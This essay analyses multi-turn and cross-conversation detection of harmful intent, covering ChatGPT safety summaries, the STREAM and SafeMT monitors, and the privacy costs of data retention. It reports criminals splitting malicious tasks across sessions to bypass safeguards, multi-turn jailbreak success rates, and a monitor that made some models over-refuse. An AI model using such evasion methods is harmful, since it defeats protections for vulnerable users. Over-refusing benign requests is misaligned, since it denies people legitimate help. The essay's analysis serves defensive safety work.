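Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is harmful, and that each of five conversations is five times as common among harmful users as among others. Given only the last conversation, the chance that the user is harmful is about 0.05%. Given all five, it is about 24%, so about three in four people with that record would still be innocent. This calculation treats the conversations as independent, but real ones aren't, and the way they fit together may be the strongest evidence.

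A provider can link conversations within one account, and sometimes across several accounts that belong to the same person. It can't link them to what that person asked another company's model or an open model running on their own computer. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that security researchers at Cisco Talos found criminals dividing their work among separate sessions. When nobody can link the pieces, the only remaining test is whether the model's reply would be acceptable for everyone who might send that one conversation.

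### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI's May 2026 update to ChatGPT addresses warning signs that appear during a long conversation and signs from an earlier one. For signs within a conversation, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training so that ChatGPT answers an ordinary-looking request more carefully if earlier messages suggest distress or an intention to harm. It may try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or guide the user towards support. This builds on the partial answers that OpenAI already trained its models to give.

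ChatGPT uses *safety summaries* to carry context between conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but does not say how long, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context matters, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond appropriately to this context.

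If $z$ is the summary, the model samples its next reply from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z, h_t)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The model recovers only the evidence that the summary contains, and the system must choose what to record before the later conversation exists. A summary works best when the first conversation contains a recognisable sign, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, and the second contains the ambiguous request. It would probably fail for Monday's request to tidy up some facts, which contains nothing that would seem worth recording.

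The method is therefore fairly well suited to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, the only areas it covers. People in distress often leave signs that an expert would recognise, while someone carefully dividing up a plan tries not to. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where people who divide up their plans are a bigger part of the problem.

### What the reported gains mean

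OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It reports these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no baseline and doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If ChatGPT used to respond safely 40% of the time, a relative gain of 50% would raise that rate to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90%. Readers also can't rank the four figures, because a low starting rate leaves more room for improvement.

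If the pass rate on the long suicide and self-harm tests grew by half, it must have started at 67% or lower, since it can't exceed 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it must have started at 50% or lower. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these tests. If OpenAI instead means that failures fell by half, the baseline could be anything.

An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), shows how much the choice of measure matters. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 77% to 91%. This change can be described as a gain of 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 18%, or a 61% cut in failures. OpenAI published both rates, so readers could calculate all three figures.

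Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. A factuality average of 4.34 is compatible with a few serious errors. If every summary scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but a false note about somebody's suicide risk could affect every conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. The scores cover only the summaries that exist, so they don't measure how often the system failed to write one when it should have.

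OpenAI also checked ordinary chats. Responses with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This is useful evidence that the update doesn't disturb everyday use, but an everyday sample would contain very few people with a serious note on file. Harmless requests from those people would be a harder test of the update. For example, someone who wrote about suicidal thoughts last month might now ask about the correct dose of a relative's medicine.

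### What a separate monitor adds

A monitor can work alongside a trained chat model. TurnGate blocks replies, but other monitors only advise the chat model.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor called STREAM, which is small enough to run beside a large model with little extra compute. People who knew the attacker's goal labelled each turn of 2,177 conversations for the type and severity of harm, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning to match the labels. When STREAM detects a harmful purpose, it adds a warning to the user's message and leaves the response to the chat model.

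The table shows attack success rates against GPT-4.1, along with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Monitor | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Granite Guardian, an existing safety classifier | 64% | 36% | 98% | 91.1% |
| STREAM's base model, untrained | 82% | 58% | 98% | 90.4% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% | 87.2% |

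The average attack success rate fell by 42.6 percentage points, from 83.3% to 40.7%, which Kuo and colleagues describe as a 51.2% reduction in relative terms. The untrained base model barely helped, so most of the gain must come from the training. But X-Teaming still succeeded nine times out of ten. The judge also counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the worst of ten possible harm scores, so the rates leave out less serious help.

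GPT-4.1's error rate on MMLU rose noticeably, from 8.7% to 12.8%, when STREAM's safety warnings were added, though Kuo and colleagues say that the chat models keep their abilities. False alarms are the likely cause. If STREAM raises false alarms on exam questions, it may well raise more on long, legitimate conversations about dangerous subjects. These tests didn't cover such conversations.

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar monitor for models that take images, along with a test set of 2,000 harmful questions about images and 8,000 conversations built from them, each two, four, six or eight turns long. All 17 models tested did worse in eight-turn conversations than on single questions. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 15% of the time with a single question, 36% with two turns and 51% with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the second turn.

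The researchers trained their monitor, a version of Gemma-3-4B, on 7,000 examples from this set. The monitor reads a conversation and writes the harmful question the user seems to be working towards and its subject area. The system then looks up a safety rule for that subject and adds the rule and the suspected intent to the chat model's instructions.

The monitor made most of the open models tested clearly safer, and worked better than an existing monitor trained on single exchanges. It did little for two older LLaVA-NeXT models, and it made two Llama 3.2 models refuse too much. One probable reason for the excess refusals is that everything in SafeMT grew from a harmful question, so the monitor had no examples of users who meant no harm. The monitor helped most with subjects such as finance and health, where the evaluation required replies to warn that they weren't professional advice. Some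 of the improvement therefore comes from added disclaimers, which have little to do with harmful intent that builds up over a conversation.

Kuo and colleagues argue that many organisations can't afford to fine-tune every model they use. They can instead train one monitor and put it in front of several models, including commercial ones whose internals they can't change. The monitor has to run on every message, but a model trained to write an assessment before it replies also has a running cost.

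A monitor has not been helping the user for the last ten turns, so it may catch attacks that the chat model misses. Suppose the chat model misses 20% of attacks and a blocking monitor misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 6% of attacks. If the monitor misses everything the chat model misses, both miss 20%. Training both on the same kinds of attack would push the shared miss rate towards 20%. A monitor that only warns is even less independent, because the chat model can disregard a correct warning. With STREAM's warnings, Crescendo succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-4.1 but 48% of the time against o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

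A developer can retrain a small monitor when a new attack appears, without changing the chat model or repeating all of the chat model's tests. Changing a safety rule in SafeMT's monitor only requires editing text. Developers can also keep the monitor when the chat model changes, though the difference between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini suggests that they would need to test the monitor with each new chat model.

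STREAM and SafeMT's monitor both read one conversation at a time, so neither can connect steps spread over several conversations. But a provider can give a monitor records that the chat model would never receive, such as activity from several accounts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Such systems work only if the provider keeps records, or at least has access to them.

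### The privacy objection

In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026), the legal scholar Christakis argues that a provider may refer a stored conversation to the police, a government may demand it, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain it, and a thief may steal it. In December 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, most of them from people with no connection to the dispute. A safety summary could be more damaging than most transcripts if exposed, because it condenses the most sensitive thing a person said into a few searchable lines.

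A warning sign can also have consequences outside the chat. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible plans for violence, and trained staff then review the conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may ban the user's accounts, and they notify the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. In 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In its May announcement, the company did not explain whether a safety summary can lead to a human review. Christakis objects that the criteria and error rates for police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public.

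Errors are unavoidable at this scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It acknowledged that detecting such rare cases means accepting some false positives. As in the earlier base-rate example, even an accurate system could flag more people wrongly than correctly.

Users have little control over this. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how to review, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, but turning memory off doesn't turn off the safety use of earlier conversations. The same is true of temporary chats, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. This is reasonable, because a safeguard does little if a dangerous user can switch it off. But OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct a safety summary, which is harder to justify, especially when factuality is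 the summaries' weaker score.

Record-keeping could even make the safety system less effective. Christakis (2026) warns that people who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses of a chatbot. If they stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT misses warning signs that could lead it to guide them to help.

One reply to the objection is to limit who can read the records and for how long. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it previously didn't retain. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* restricts human access to a small group of approved reviewers, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the records automatically after 30 days, except for flagged content and material it must keep by law.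 Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

Another approach is to let automated systems look for patterns without letting the provider's staff read the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews such a system, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can act on it. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar option that Anthropic designed after customers objected to its retention rule. Its alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well for stolen passwords or a rogue employee,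 but less well if the customer is misusing the model.

A provider could go further and make conversations unreadable even to itself. Christakis points to a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026, in which sealed hardware processes the chat and Meta can't read it. This blocks most of the ways a conversation could leak, but Meta also can't step in if someone is in danger. Automated checks that pass on only a category and severity might offer consumers a compromise. But OpenAI has so far designed its system for business and API customers, Axios notes, and the people whose crises end up in safety summaries mostly use ordinary ChatGPT accounts.
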